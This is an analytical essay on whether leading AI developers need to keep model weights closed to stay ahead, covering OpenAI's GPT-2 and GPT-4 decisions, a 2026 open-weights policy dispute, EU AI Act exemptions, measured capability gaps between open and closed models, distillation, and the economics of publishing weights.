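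At first, there was little evidence of the dangers. EFF, a digital rights group, criticised OpenAI that February for hinting at dangers without giving evidence. Oren Etzioni, who ran another AI laboratory that staged its releases, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

Substitutes for GPT-2 also appeared quickly. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, an independent researcher named Conor Leahy announced that he had replicated it too and intended to publish the result in defiance of OpenAI. Other developers had released larger models by November, but OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to provide a test case of a complete staged release. By then, setting an example had become a more important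 reason for the delay than preventing harm.

OpenAI seems to have been sincere but too cautious about GPT-2. Still, the delay did little harm, and nobody could have been sure in February how people would use the model.

### GPT-4

Four years later, when OpenAI was selling access to its models, it gave a different explanation. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as the reasons for leaving out the model's size, hardware, training computation, data and training method. OpenAI also kept the model's weights private.

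The scope of this restriction is hard to justify. Knowing how many weights GPT-4 has would not help anyone write a phishing email. Bostrom's argument defends the restriction better, since details of the training method could help less careful developers catch up. But OpenAI gave two reasons for one long list of omissions, so readers cannot tell which details it withheld for safety and which to keep them from competitors. It also gave no date or condition for disclosing them.

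OpenAI did publish a long account of the model's risks and of how outside experts had tested it. It also planned to show more technical details to third parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against scientific openness. That would have been a real check if OpenAI had named the advisers and published their conclusions, but it didn't promise to do either in the report.

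Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was more candid in an April 2023 talk hosted by Stanford's STVP (*Inside OpenAI*, Stanford eCorner, 2023). In a clip from the talk (STVP, 2024), he said that models were not yet capable enough for safety to be driving closure. He described the field as being in a "competitive phase" at the time, but expected safety to become the obvious reason as capabilities grew.

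By this account, competition mattered more than safety in the decision to close GPT-4. OpenAI's later safety reasons may still be true. Sutskever's prediction looks reasonable now that models can break into computers, and a company can start with a commercial reason for closure and later have a better one. But the dangers of OpenAI's newest models can't explain why it withheld the details of GPT-4.

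Critics were suspicious of OpenAI's support for regulation. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) notes that its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted rules to impose safety standards on other developers while his company quickly commercialised its own products. The paper advises regulators to weigh safety against market concentration for themselves.

### The open-weights dispute of July 2026

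The same suspicion dominated the debate after Kimi K3's release, when American officials were considering restricting Chinese open models. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X on July 19 that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open source competition". According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics including Sacks described the danger as regulatory capture, meaning that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for others to release models.

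Five days later, 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter urging the government to avoid premature restrictions on open models. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that closed models can also fail or be misused, that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that outside researchers can find flaws in open models and develop safeguards. They also defend distillation as a common technique, while accepting that companies may object to unlawful copying.

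The signatories had interests too. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) says that none of the original 25 sold access to a closed frontier model of its own. That is nearly right, although Meta had kept Muse Spark closed and Microsoft resells OpenAI's models. Nvidia sells chips to the many companies that run open models themselves, whereas Google and Amazon design some of their own chips. Artzi adds that Nvidia benefits when no AI developer is large enough to make its own chips, and that academics like himself depend on open models for their research. The letter also asks policymakers to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers, which would probably mean buying more of Nvidia's products.

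OpenAI and Google signed the letter over the following weekend, and by August 3 Microsoft listed more than 270 signatories. Signing is weak evidence of a commitment to openness, because the letter doesn't oblige anyone to publish a model. OpenAI could defend open weights in public and still keep its best models closed. It could also sign despite its recent warning against distillation, because the letter leaves room for action against unlawful copying.

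Amodei replied on July 27 that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open models. He admitted that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but wrote that this "has never been my goal". He rejected the letter's suggestion that open weights necessarily help defenders more than attackers. Instead of a ban, he asked for tighter controls on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

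Sacks's charge therefore overstates what Anthropic publicly asked for. But a company can harm its competitors without asking for a ban, so each of the three measures needs testing separately.

Mandatory testing does well because it would target dangerous capabilities and apply to Anthropic's own models, while Amodei would exempt less capable ones. Who ran the tests would determine whether outsiders could check the results. Axios reports in its account of Anthropic's isolation that the company had proposed a regulator modelled on the one for American aviation. That would be better than letting developers judge themselves.

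Techdirt objects that compulsory testing can become so expensive that only the largest companies can afford it. If the tests cost $5 million, they add 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion model but 10% to the cost of a $50 million one. Amodei's exemption wouldn't help a small developer that built a very capable model cheaply. A government could remove most of this disadvantage by paying for the tests.

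The proposal on distillation is harder to defend, because Amodei doesn't limit it to companies that work for hostile governments. A general rule would also protect Anthropic from American and European competitors, and Anthropic would give up very little, because a leading developer gains little by copying weaker models. Techdirt's objection is weaker. It argues that the measure adds nothing to safety, because testing would catch a dangerous model however its developer had trained it. That is true of misuse by criminals, but Amodei's main argument for the measure concerns the Chinese government, which could use a distilled model in secret without submitting it to any test.

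Chip controls match Amodei's stated fear more closely. But they are broad, because the same chips train harmless models, and they would also hold back the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open models. The controls would reduce Nvidia's sales but not Anthropic's, so each company's position on chips suits its business.

Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, yet Anthropic has never published one. Safety is a reason to withhold Mythos Preview, but not to withhold much older and weaker models. If Anthropic is withholding those to avoid helping rivals, it should defend that as a commercial decision.

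The letter's signatories also need more evidence for their claim that openness would improve security, which they based mostly on the history of open-source software. Nobody can read a model's weights the way outsiders can read a program's source code, where they can often repair a fault directly. Amodei offered little direct evidence for his opposite suspicion, though he proposed testing to settle the question.

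### Payment as a test in EU law

The EU's AI Act excuses developers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, and payment is part of the legal test for this exemption. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and offer the model under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute it, according to Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024).

However, the European Commission's *Recital 103* excludes anything developers charge for or otherwise make money from, including through technical support or a software platform. It also treats some uses of personal data as payment, and makes an exception for transactions between very small businesses.

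A literal reading favours developers with another source of income. A start-up that publishes a model and earns its income by selling support for it could lose the exemption, while an advertising company that gives away an identical model could keep it. Charging for support doesn't make the start-up's model more dangerous, and the fees may be the only way it can afford to publish the next one. Recitals aren't binding, and Orrick notes that the Act doesn't define "open source", so the Commission has some room to interpret the exemption less strictly.

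The Act deals with danger more directly through a separate category for models with "systemic risk", mainly the most capable ones. Developers of these models cannot use the exemption even if they give the models away and earn nothing from them.

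## How far ahead are the large closed developers, and why?

Premise 3 is that large firms lead because of their money and computing power, whether or not they close their models. Researchers usually measure the lead as a capability gap, meaning how many months earlier the best closed models reached the level that the best open-weight models have now. Most estimates from 2026 are between two and seven months.

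The gap is between open and closed models, which is not quite the same as a gap between small and large firms. Amazon, one of the largest companies in the world, publishes open weights. If Anthropic published the weights of its best model, the gap would nearly vanish even though no other developer had caught up.

### Looking back and looking ahead

Suppose the best closed model scores 160 on some test and the best open one scores 152. If closed models passed 152 four months ago, the open model is four months behind. But open developers may need more or less than four months to reach 160. If they gain one point a month, they need eight. In general, if the scores are *G* points apart and closed models have been gaining *a* points a month, the open model is *G*/*a* months behind. If open models gain *b* points a month, they need *G*/*b* months to reach the closed model's current score.

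Open models sometimes look better on the second measure. METR, a research organisation, rates a model by how long a person would need for the tasks it completes half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's results to estimate that open models are 4.4 months behind. The length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so they can now handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. For open models, that length doubles every 3.9 months. At that rate, they would need 3.1 months to match today's closed models.

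Measuring the lag by looking back also doesn't account for how far the leader has moved. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. Five days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which raised the record on Epoch AI's general index from 169 to 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). By this measure, K3.1 Pro's lag grew by five days, the same as if Anthropic had released nothing.

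Estimating how long a follower will need to catch up requires a forecast. In July, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3 between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind the US frontier. It forecast from Moonshot's own trend that the company would match Claude Mythos Preview in late December, about five months later. The slower trend for Chinese models as a whole pointed to March 2027. Moonshot probably matched Mythos Preview in general ability sooner than forecast, because K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, a later and stronger model, on a different index in early November.

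### Measuring general ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. It assumes that each model has a single capability, *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *k*. A model's expected score on a benchmark is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*k*(*C* − *D*))), which is 50% when capability equals difficulty. Fitting all these values together makes it possible to compare models that were not tested on the same benchmarks.

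In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open models had trailed by an average of three months, or about 7 points, since January 2023. In May 2026, it reported an average gap of four months and 8 points for the year so far, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

For the later estimate, the researchers took the best open model available on each day and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. They recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted the two models as level if the open one scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. This rule is generous to open models, and the average gap rose to six months when the researchers required the open model to have the higher score outright.

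The measured gap also depends on the date of measurement. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared. If a new open model arrived every four months and was always two months behind on release, the gap would grow from two months to six before each new release and average four. Estimates of two months and four months can therefore describe the same situation, the first measured at release and the second averaged over time.

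The choice of benchmarks can change the answer even more. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, ahead of Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both on 53, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, on 58. In June, Dborin (2026) extended the trend on that index in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* and found that the gap would reach zero on December 3. But when he averaged the gap over 18 separate benchmarks, it had stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka counted 93 days on December 3, the date when the index trend had predicted no gap.

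When Moonshot released K3, more than half of the main index's weight went to agent tasks and short programming problems, which suit the best Chinese models. K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In September, Epoch AI found that open models also trailed closed models by about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

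Public benchmarks probably make open models look better than they are. Epoch AI points to evidence that open models do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, found that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on benchmarks they selected, but they still preferred Fable for daily work. They attribute this preference partly to the tools Anthropic built around Fable, which a test of the model alone would not measure.

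### Measuring hacking ability

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws and breaking codes. A technically minded novice could solve the 18 easiest tasks, while the 8 hardest need a specialist with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

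The institute also ran simulated attacks on whole networks. One has 32 steps across about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. These longer tests are weaker evidence because there are few of them, and a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to keep to a long plan. The networks also had no active defenders.

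AISI had found a gap of six to ten months in unpublished tests of models from January to September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. The open models were also cheaper. At list prices, one long attack run cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The true gap may be slightly smaller, because the testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models.

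Epoch AI estimated that in October open models were six to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). By October the best closed models had reached 171. Open models look further behind here than in the British result because the October figure includes the time since GLM-5.3's release in August. Counted from that release, the gap was about five months, which is well within the British range. Lyptus Research estimated the gap at 5.7 months in a study of 291 tasks, which The Decoder covered.

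Some of the gap in hacking ability between closed and open models is deliberate. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attacks and reduced it before publishing the weights. A low score from a model weakened in this way is weak evidence of what its developer could build. Defenders who are counting on the gap for time to prepare should not assume that every developer will weaken its models before release.

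### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these comparisons start when a model becomes available, but its developer has it earlier. Anthropic's employees were using a version of Mythos Preview by February 24, six weeks before the company announced it. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that 114 days passed between the end of Mythos Preview's training and the release of Fable 5, the first model of its class that anyone could buy. OpenAI had GPT-4 for 218 days before releasing it.

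Open developers also wait before releasing their models, so only the difference in waiting times adds to the lead. If a closed developer holds a model for 114 days and an open one holds its model for 30, the closed developer's real lead is 84 days longer than the lead measured by release dates. Kimi K3 looked 95 days behind on release by Raschka's count, and another 84 days would nearly double that gap. Nobody outside the companies knows the usual waiting times, and a closed developer may keep its best model for its own research indefinitely.

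### What the large developers have more of

Computing power is the easiest advantage to measure. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Most of the money goes to experiments rather than the final training run, so a richer laboratory can try more ideas and check whether they work at large scale. Export controls make this gap hard to close. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

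The large American laboratories also pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living. User data should also help, since millions of customers show a developer where its model fails at real work. No public study measures how much it helps.

The lead is surprisingly short given these advantages. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, expected a wider and growing lead, and suggests that returns to computing power may diminish. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same number of points to a model's score, a developer with a tenth as much stays a fixed number of points behind.

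Efficiency also improves quickly. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one eleventh of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5, and nearly matched its score (148 against 150) less than six months later. Using more computing power does not guarantee a lead. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used seven to eight times as much as GPT-5 and scored 147. The computing power figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, but the differences are large enough to remain even if the estimates are well off.

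### How followers catch up

A developer that is behind can read published research, hire people who worked at the leading company, or work out a method from the little that is public. Knowing that something can be done also helps a great deal. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a similar system in about seven months from a rough description. The team's system used perhaps half the computing power and scored about 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek published its own reasoning model, R1, just over four months later.

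Lambert adds that Chinese labs build openly on one another's work, which spreads good methods faster than conversations between friends in Silicon Valley do.

Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference in computing power. Ideas and staff move in both directions between leaders and followers. Followers also still have research costs despite copying, and MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Even a follower that fully understood a new model on the day of its release might need three months to train its own.

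### How much does distillation matter?

Distillation favours followers more clearly, because only they have a stronger model's answers to train on. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into smaller models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and alleges that MiniMax alone had at least 10 million exchanges with it. If each exchange averaged 10,000 tokens, that would be at least 100 billion tokens.

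Distillation transfers some abilities more easily than others. The smallest model distilled from R1 scored 84% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with R1's 97%. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 34% to R1's 72%, and guessing would have earned about 25%. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation lets a follower get close to the frontier with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. It considers distillation the most convincing explanation of how poorer laboratories keep up.

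In February, Lambert also attributed a large part of the catching up to distillation, but he expected it to matter less from then on. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked in those attempts. The developer has to build the tasks and pay for the computing. K3.1 Pro fits his view, since Maier reports that it has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in having had much more reinforcement learning. However, a developer can also use a stronger model to grade the attempts, and the resulting model would then have benefited from the stronger model without copying its answers.

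*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* finds that since autumn 2025 the leading Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index. This does not settle the dispute, because the faster progress could be due to distillation, training for public benchmarks, or the fact that following is easier than leading.

A better test would be a model that followers could not query. Mythos Preview came close, because few outsiders had access to it. GLM-5.3 still nearly matched it in some hacking tests, which suggests Z.ai did much of the work itself. But Z.ai could instead have learned from GPT-5.5, which had been on sale since April and scores slightly higher than GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's hacking index.

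### A gap that opens and closes

Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis think that a leading laboratory discovers a new method and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and close the gap. They think it is a mistake to look for one continuous trend, so they divide the history of language models into three periods. They use different benchmarks for each period because old tests are no longer useful for comparing models once every good model does well on them. Within each period, they set the best result on each benchmark to 100 and average the scores.

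| Period | First closed model | Open model that caught up | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |

The first figure counts from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. The time roughly halves in each period, but there are only three cases, and the result depends on which models are chosen. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open models took six months to pass it.

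The overall gap can stay steady even when open models catch up faster with the first model of each period. Llama 3.1 405B ended a wait of about 17 months, but Raschka puts it only 71 days behind on release, because it had far surpassed GPT-3.5 Turbo and matched a much newer model. Lambert found in February that the gap was steady at about six months, and Epoch AI's average estimate of it rose slightly between its two studies. Followers may be copying each new method sooner, while the leaders, who now release models far more often, also move on sooner.

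### Secrecy or resources?

The lead widens and narrows with each new method, which suggests that it does not come only from computing power. Keeping a method secret seems to give its inventor a head start that runs out within months. In the latest period, followers took five to six months to catch up, and training alone might have taken three of those. If so, publishing the method on the day of release would have saved them two or three months at most. Publishing it earlier could have saved more, and publishing the weights would have let everyone use the model immediately.

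Resources better explain why the same few companies keep getting ahead. Google developed the basic design of modern language models and OpenAI developed the first reasoning models, and both had plenty of computing power. But resources are not enough. Amazon can afford far more chips than Moonshot, yet by Raschka's count, Amazon's open model Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out on December 1, nearly three times as far behind as Moonshot's K3.1 Pro had been.

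Amazon may have lacked secret methods, or it may have lacked experienced staff, good data or a few more years of practice. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tried to separate such advantages from computing power by estimating how much performance each developer gets from the same amount of it. All the major developers were more efficient than small ones, DeepSeek by a factor of 2.3 and Microsoft by a factor of 60.5. Computing power varied more, with the most heavily trained models in the sample using over a thousand times as much as the least heavily trained.

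Such an estimate shows that know-how matters, but it doesn't show that secrecy protects it. DeepSeek publishes its weights and many of its methods, and its advantage could come from applying widely known methods well. Microsoft's figure may be due in large part to its small Phi models. Microsoft published the weights of those models too, and trained them partly on text generated by OpenAI's models.

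The leading laboratories also owe their secrets partly to their wealth, because they find new methods by running experiments that others cannot afford. The most advanced developers are all both rich and closed, so comparing them with everyone else cannot show whether wealth or closure keeps them ahead.

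## Could a large firm stay ahead without closing its models?

The leading developers are all rich and closed, so we have to infer what would happen if one of them published its best model. Its rivals might catch up technically, or it might keep its technical lead for a while but earn too little to train the next model. Premise 4, that large firms don't need closure to stay ahead, is true only if a firm can avoid both outcomes.

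### What published weights give away

Published weights save a rival the cost of pre-training, though they don't show it how to build the next model. *The Structural Case for Open-Source AI* (Gee, 2026) mentions that the software company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi. A large competitor could do the same with a leader's weights and add its own reinforcement learning. The leader's advantage would then be whatever it had not yet released.

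Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used weekly sales on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026 to measure how quickly models and leads lose their value. They found that a set of weights that was among the most capable tenth when it arrived lost about 96% of its share of market revenue in a year. A developer's lead in capability, which it carries from one model version to the next through its data, methods and infrastructure, shrank by only 39% to 50% a year. The estimate for the lead is much less certain, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 76%. Still, a firm that publishes year-old weights probably gives away much less than one that publishes its current methods.

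Leading firms also stay ahead by constantly releasing new models. Anthropic had the highest revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks, although each of its versions soon lost most of its share. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a leading developer that stopped releasing models would lose about 87% of its market share in a year. Keeping old weights secret would do little to prevent that loss. But Anthropic kept all of those versions closed, so we can't tell from its record what would have happened if rivals had received each version's weights on the day of release.

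### Making money from something anyone can copy

In 1986 the economist David Teece asked why inventors so often lose to imitators. The main example in a revised version of his paper, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, is EMI, a British company that sold records and electronics. EMI developed the CAT scanner, which Teece calls the greatest advance in radiology since X-rays, and introduced it in the United States in 1973. Within six years it had lost the market lead to companies that entered later, and by the eighth year it had left the business.

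Teece explains such cases by what he calls complementary assets, the other things a company needs to sell an invention, such as manufacturing, marketing and after-sales support. An inventor protected by patents or secrecy has time to build or buy these assets, but if the invention is easy to imitate, most of the profit goes to companies that already have them.

Some complementary assets give more protection than others. A company can make running shoes with mostly general-purpose equipment, so owning a shoe factory gives it little advantage. Mazda's rotary engine, by contrast, needed specialised repair shops, which in turn depended on the engine. A company that controls such a specialised asset can profit from an invention even after others have copied it.

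Published weights are extremely easy to copy, so on Teece's account the profit from them should go to companies that can host models at scale, reach customers, provide support or make chips.

Hosting on standard chips gives a developer little protection, because many companies can do it. Zhang and colleagues report that most of the revenue from open-weight models on OpenRouter went to outside hosts, not the developers. In the median case, the cheapest outside host charged 27% of the developer's price. Hosts also gained from open databases. Gee points out that licence revenue moved from Oracle, which sells a proprietary database, to services such as Amazon's, which run the open database MySQL for customers.

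The developer in the earlier example spends $1 billion on a model that costs $1 a unit to run. Suppose it publishes the weights, cheaper access raises total use from 500 million units to 2 billion, and the developer keeps half the customers. It must then charge $2 a unit to recover its costs, twice what its competitors need to charge. If total use stays at 500 million units, it must charge $5. Neither price covers the cost of failed projects. Some customers would pay double for a familiar name and a reliable service, but few would pay five times as much.

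Distribution is harder to copy. Most people who use ChatGPT would never rent a server to run a model, so OpenAI could probably keep many of them even if it published the weights. It would be more vulnerable to companies with their own large audiences, such as Apple or Google, which could put the same model on their phones. A firm can also sell support, as Red Hat did with Linux, but customers pay for it mainly when a system is hard to run.

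Chips are the most specialised of these assets. Google designs its own chips and can design models that run especially well on them. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) notes that Google has benefited from openness because it drew customers to its AI servers.

Premise 4 is therefore much easier to defend for Google than for Anthropic. Google has chips, a cloud business and billions of users, while Anthropic rents much of its computing power from companies that could host its models if it published them. Closure gives Anthropic time to acquire complementary assets of its own. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2025), in *Old Moats for New Models*, apply Teece's ideas to generative AI and expect a few firms to dominate because they control such assets. They think the best hope for open AI may be a "rogue" technology giant that uses openness to weaken the others.

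### Openness as a competitive choice

In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a mathematical model of how a developer chooses its price and degree of openness together. In the first period, the developer sells access to its AI model to a company that builds an application. In the second, a rival offers that company a different AI model at a low price.

Openness makes the developer's model easier to adapt, so the customer uses it more. But some of what the developer publishes, such as tools and configurations, also makes it easier for the customer to switch to the rival's model later. The customer's experience with the model encourages it to stay, because people who know a model well can adapt its successor more easily. The customer stays when *kQ* ≥ η, where *Q* is how much it used the model in the first period, *k* is how much each unit of that experience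 helps, and η is the developer's openness.

With the values Xu and colleagues use in one illustration, the developer's best choices are as follows:

| Value of experience (*k*) | Fee in the first period | Openness (maximum 1.5) | Does the customer stay? | Name of the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.5 | No | Harvest |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.33 | Yes | Defend |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.29 | Yes | Dominate |

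If experience is worth little, keeping the customer would cost too much, so the developer opens fully and charges a high fee while it can. If experience is worth somewhat more, the developer restricts openness to stop the customer from leaving. If it is worth a lot, the developer can be fairly open, because a low fee encourages the customer to build experience that a rival can't match.

In the middle case, the developer restricts openness and earns 7.9, just over 1% more than the 7.8 it would have earned with full openness. A firm's decision to restrict openness is therefore not evidence that it needed the restriction to survive.

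Xu and colleagues also find that forcing a developer to be fully open can backfire. A developer that would have charged a low fee to keep its customer may stop trying to keep that customer and charge a high fee instead. The customer may then do less with the model, even though it is easier to adapt.

However, the model leaves out the hardest problem, which is that outside hosts can undercut the price a fully open developer charges for access. It also assumes that rival AI models are equally capable and that nobody has to spend money on research to keep them so. It explains why a firm might vary its openness, but we can't use it to determine whether a firm that publishes its best weights could pay for the next ones.

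In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Habibi (2025) considers a developer that can either publish its AI model and benefit from other people's improvements, or keep it closed for another period and sell access. A firm with few products that use AI gains little from a better model, so it prefers to sell access. A firm that owns nearly all such products already does most of the useful development itself, so outsiders add little. A firm between these extremes has the most reason to publish. Habibi thinks even the largest technology companies may be in this position, because AI has so many uses.

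### Nvidia, Meta and DeepSeek

Nvidia has the clearest commercial reason to publish its models. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*, it plans to spend $26 billion on open-weight models over five years, or about $5.2 billion a year. AI models and chips are complements, so each sells better when the other becomes cheaper. If Nvidia keeps 70 cents of each extra dollar of chip sales after production costs, the spending breaks even once the models add about $7.4 billion a year in chip sales, which is a few percent of Nvidia's sales.

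Gee compares this with Intel's decision to make motherboards in 1995. Intel wanted cheaper computers so that it could sell more processors, but it had about 85% of the processor market, so cutting processor prices would have cost it money on most computers sold. With only about 15% of the motherboard market, it could push down prices there at much less cost to itself.

Nvidia also learns from making models. Nvidia's *Open Secret* describes how work on its Nemotron models produced a way to store each training number in four bits, and this method is now influencing the design of its future systems. But when Nvidia launched Nemotron 3, it said that developers were relying on proprietary models for the most advanced reasoning and using open ones to cut costs. Nvidia can clearly afford to publish its models, but none of them has led the field yet.

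Meta could afford to publish its models because it earns its money from advertising. Jamison and Yu quote its 2024 statement that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". It made its Llama weights widely available through 2025, but in April 2026 it released Muse Spark only through its own apps and a programming interface. Meta still had its advertising income, so a lack of other funding probably wasn't why it closed the model. In August, The Information's *Why Nvidia Is Trying To Develop The World’s Best Open-Source AI Models* reported that Meta would open-source the flagship Muse Spark 1.2. Changing direction twice within a year suggests that Meta could afford either strategy.

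DeepSeek relied on its parent hedge fund for years, and its founder said it lost nothing by publishing. But by late June 2026 it had raised outside capital for the first time, Gee reports, and new investors usually expect a return. In August it raised the low introductory price of V4 Flash after the model became popular, according to Zhang and colleagues. A developer can raise the price of an open model only while outside hosts are short of chips or customers prefer the original service.

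Jamison and Yu compared Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral, and found a clear short-term benefit from openness only for Alibaba, which sells hosted access to its open Qwen models. But every model in their study had published weights, and the companies differed only in things like licences, training data and documentation. We therefore can't infer from the study what Alibaba gained by publishing the weights themselves.

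### Open when behind, closed when ahead

In September 2026 the AI researcher James Betker argued in *Open Weight Durability* that companies publish weights when they are behind and stop when they think they are ahead. He gives Meta as an example and doubts that a Chinese laboratory would publish a model that beat Claude and GPT. He thinks the companies sincerely support openness but would cut back on it if keeping their models closed became valuable enough.

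Betker is nearly certain that no company recoups the cost of its open models. He attributes the releases to overinvestment in AI, the lead of OpenAI and Anthropic, the prestige of openness, and lax regulation, none of which has to last. Companies used to benefit when outside programmers built software for their open models, but he thinks this matters less now that most models work with the same software. He expects chip makers such as Nvidia to be more dependable sources of open models.

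Some statistical evidence supports this pattern. Habibi found that developers were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to publish a model that scored 10 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the best open model available. The largest technology companies were about 20% more likely to publish than other businesses, as we would expect if their other products pay for the models. Google keeps its largest models closed and publishes smaller ones, which is consistent with both findings.

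Moonshot has come closest so far to testing Betker's prediction. It published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November even though the model ranked second on one general index. Because the model wasn't first, Moonshot hasn't yet faced the choice Betker describes. If a Chinese company took the lead and then stopped publishing, it might do so for reasons other than money. Özcan and colleagues note that the Chinese government might restrict open releases to protect its strategic interests.

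Even if Betker is right about every company, the pattern shows only that closing a model is more profitable for a leader than publishing it. Suppose one leader would make $6 billion by closing its model and $1 billion by publishing it, while another would make $1 billion by closing and lose $2 billion by publishing. Both will close their models, but only the second has to do so to avoid a loss. Google and Meta probably resemble the first because they have other large businesses, while Anthropic probably resembles the second, at least for its newest models.

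A defender of closure could reply that a firm in a race needs the extra profit. If a closed firm has $10 billion to spend on its next model and an equally good open firm has $4 billion, the open firm may fall behind even though it is profitable. How far depends on how much the extra spending improves the model. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same number of points to a model's score, spending 2.5 times as much would give the closed firm about 40% of the lead that spending ten times as much would. The open firm could then stay fairly close behind.

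This objection applies to a firm that opens its models alone. If all the leading firms opened theirs together, none would have the advantage over the others that comes from staying closed. But they would all have less to spend, and any firm that refused to join them would benefit.

### Publishing later

A developer could sell access to a model while it is new, then publish the weights after earning most of the revenue. If a model's revenue halves every *h* months, keeping it closed for *t* months earns a share 1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*) of what it would earn if it stayed closed forever. With a half-life of four months, a year of closure covers three halvings and earns 87.5%.

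| Half-life of revenue | Captured in 6 months | Captured in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 87.5% | 98.4% |
| 4 months | 64.6% | 87.5% |
| 6 months | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| 12 months | 29.3% | 50.0% |

Actual half-lives are hard to estimate, because a model can lose market share while the market grows. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier version's share of revenue halved in twelve weeks, but OpenRouter's total revenue was growing so fast that the typical version still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than soon after launch. The largest developers' own revenue grew more slowly. At that slower rate of growth, a version's revenue would fall by 67% to 78% in its first year, a half-life of about five and a half to seven and a half months. A year of closure would then capture 67% to 78% of lifetime revenue.

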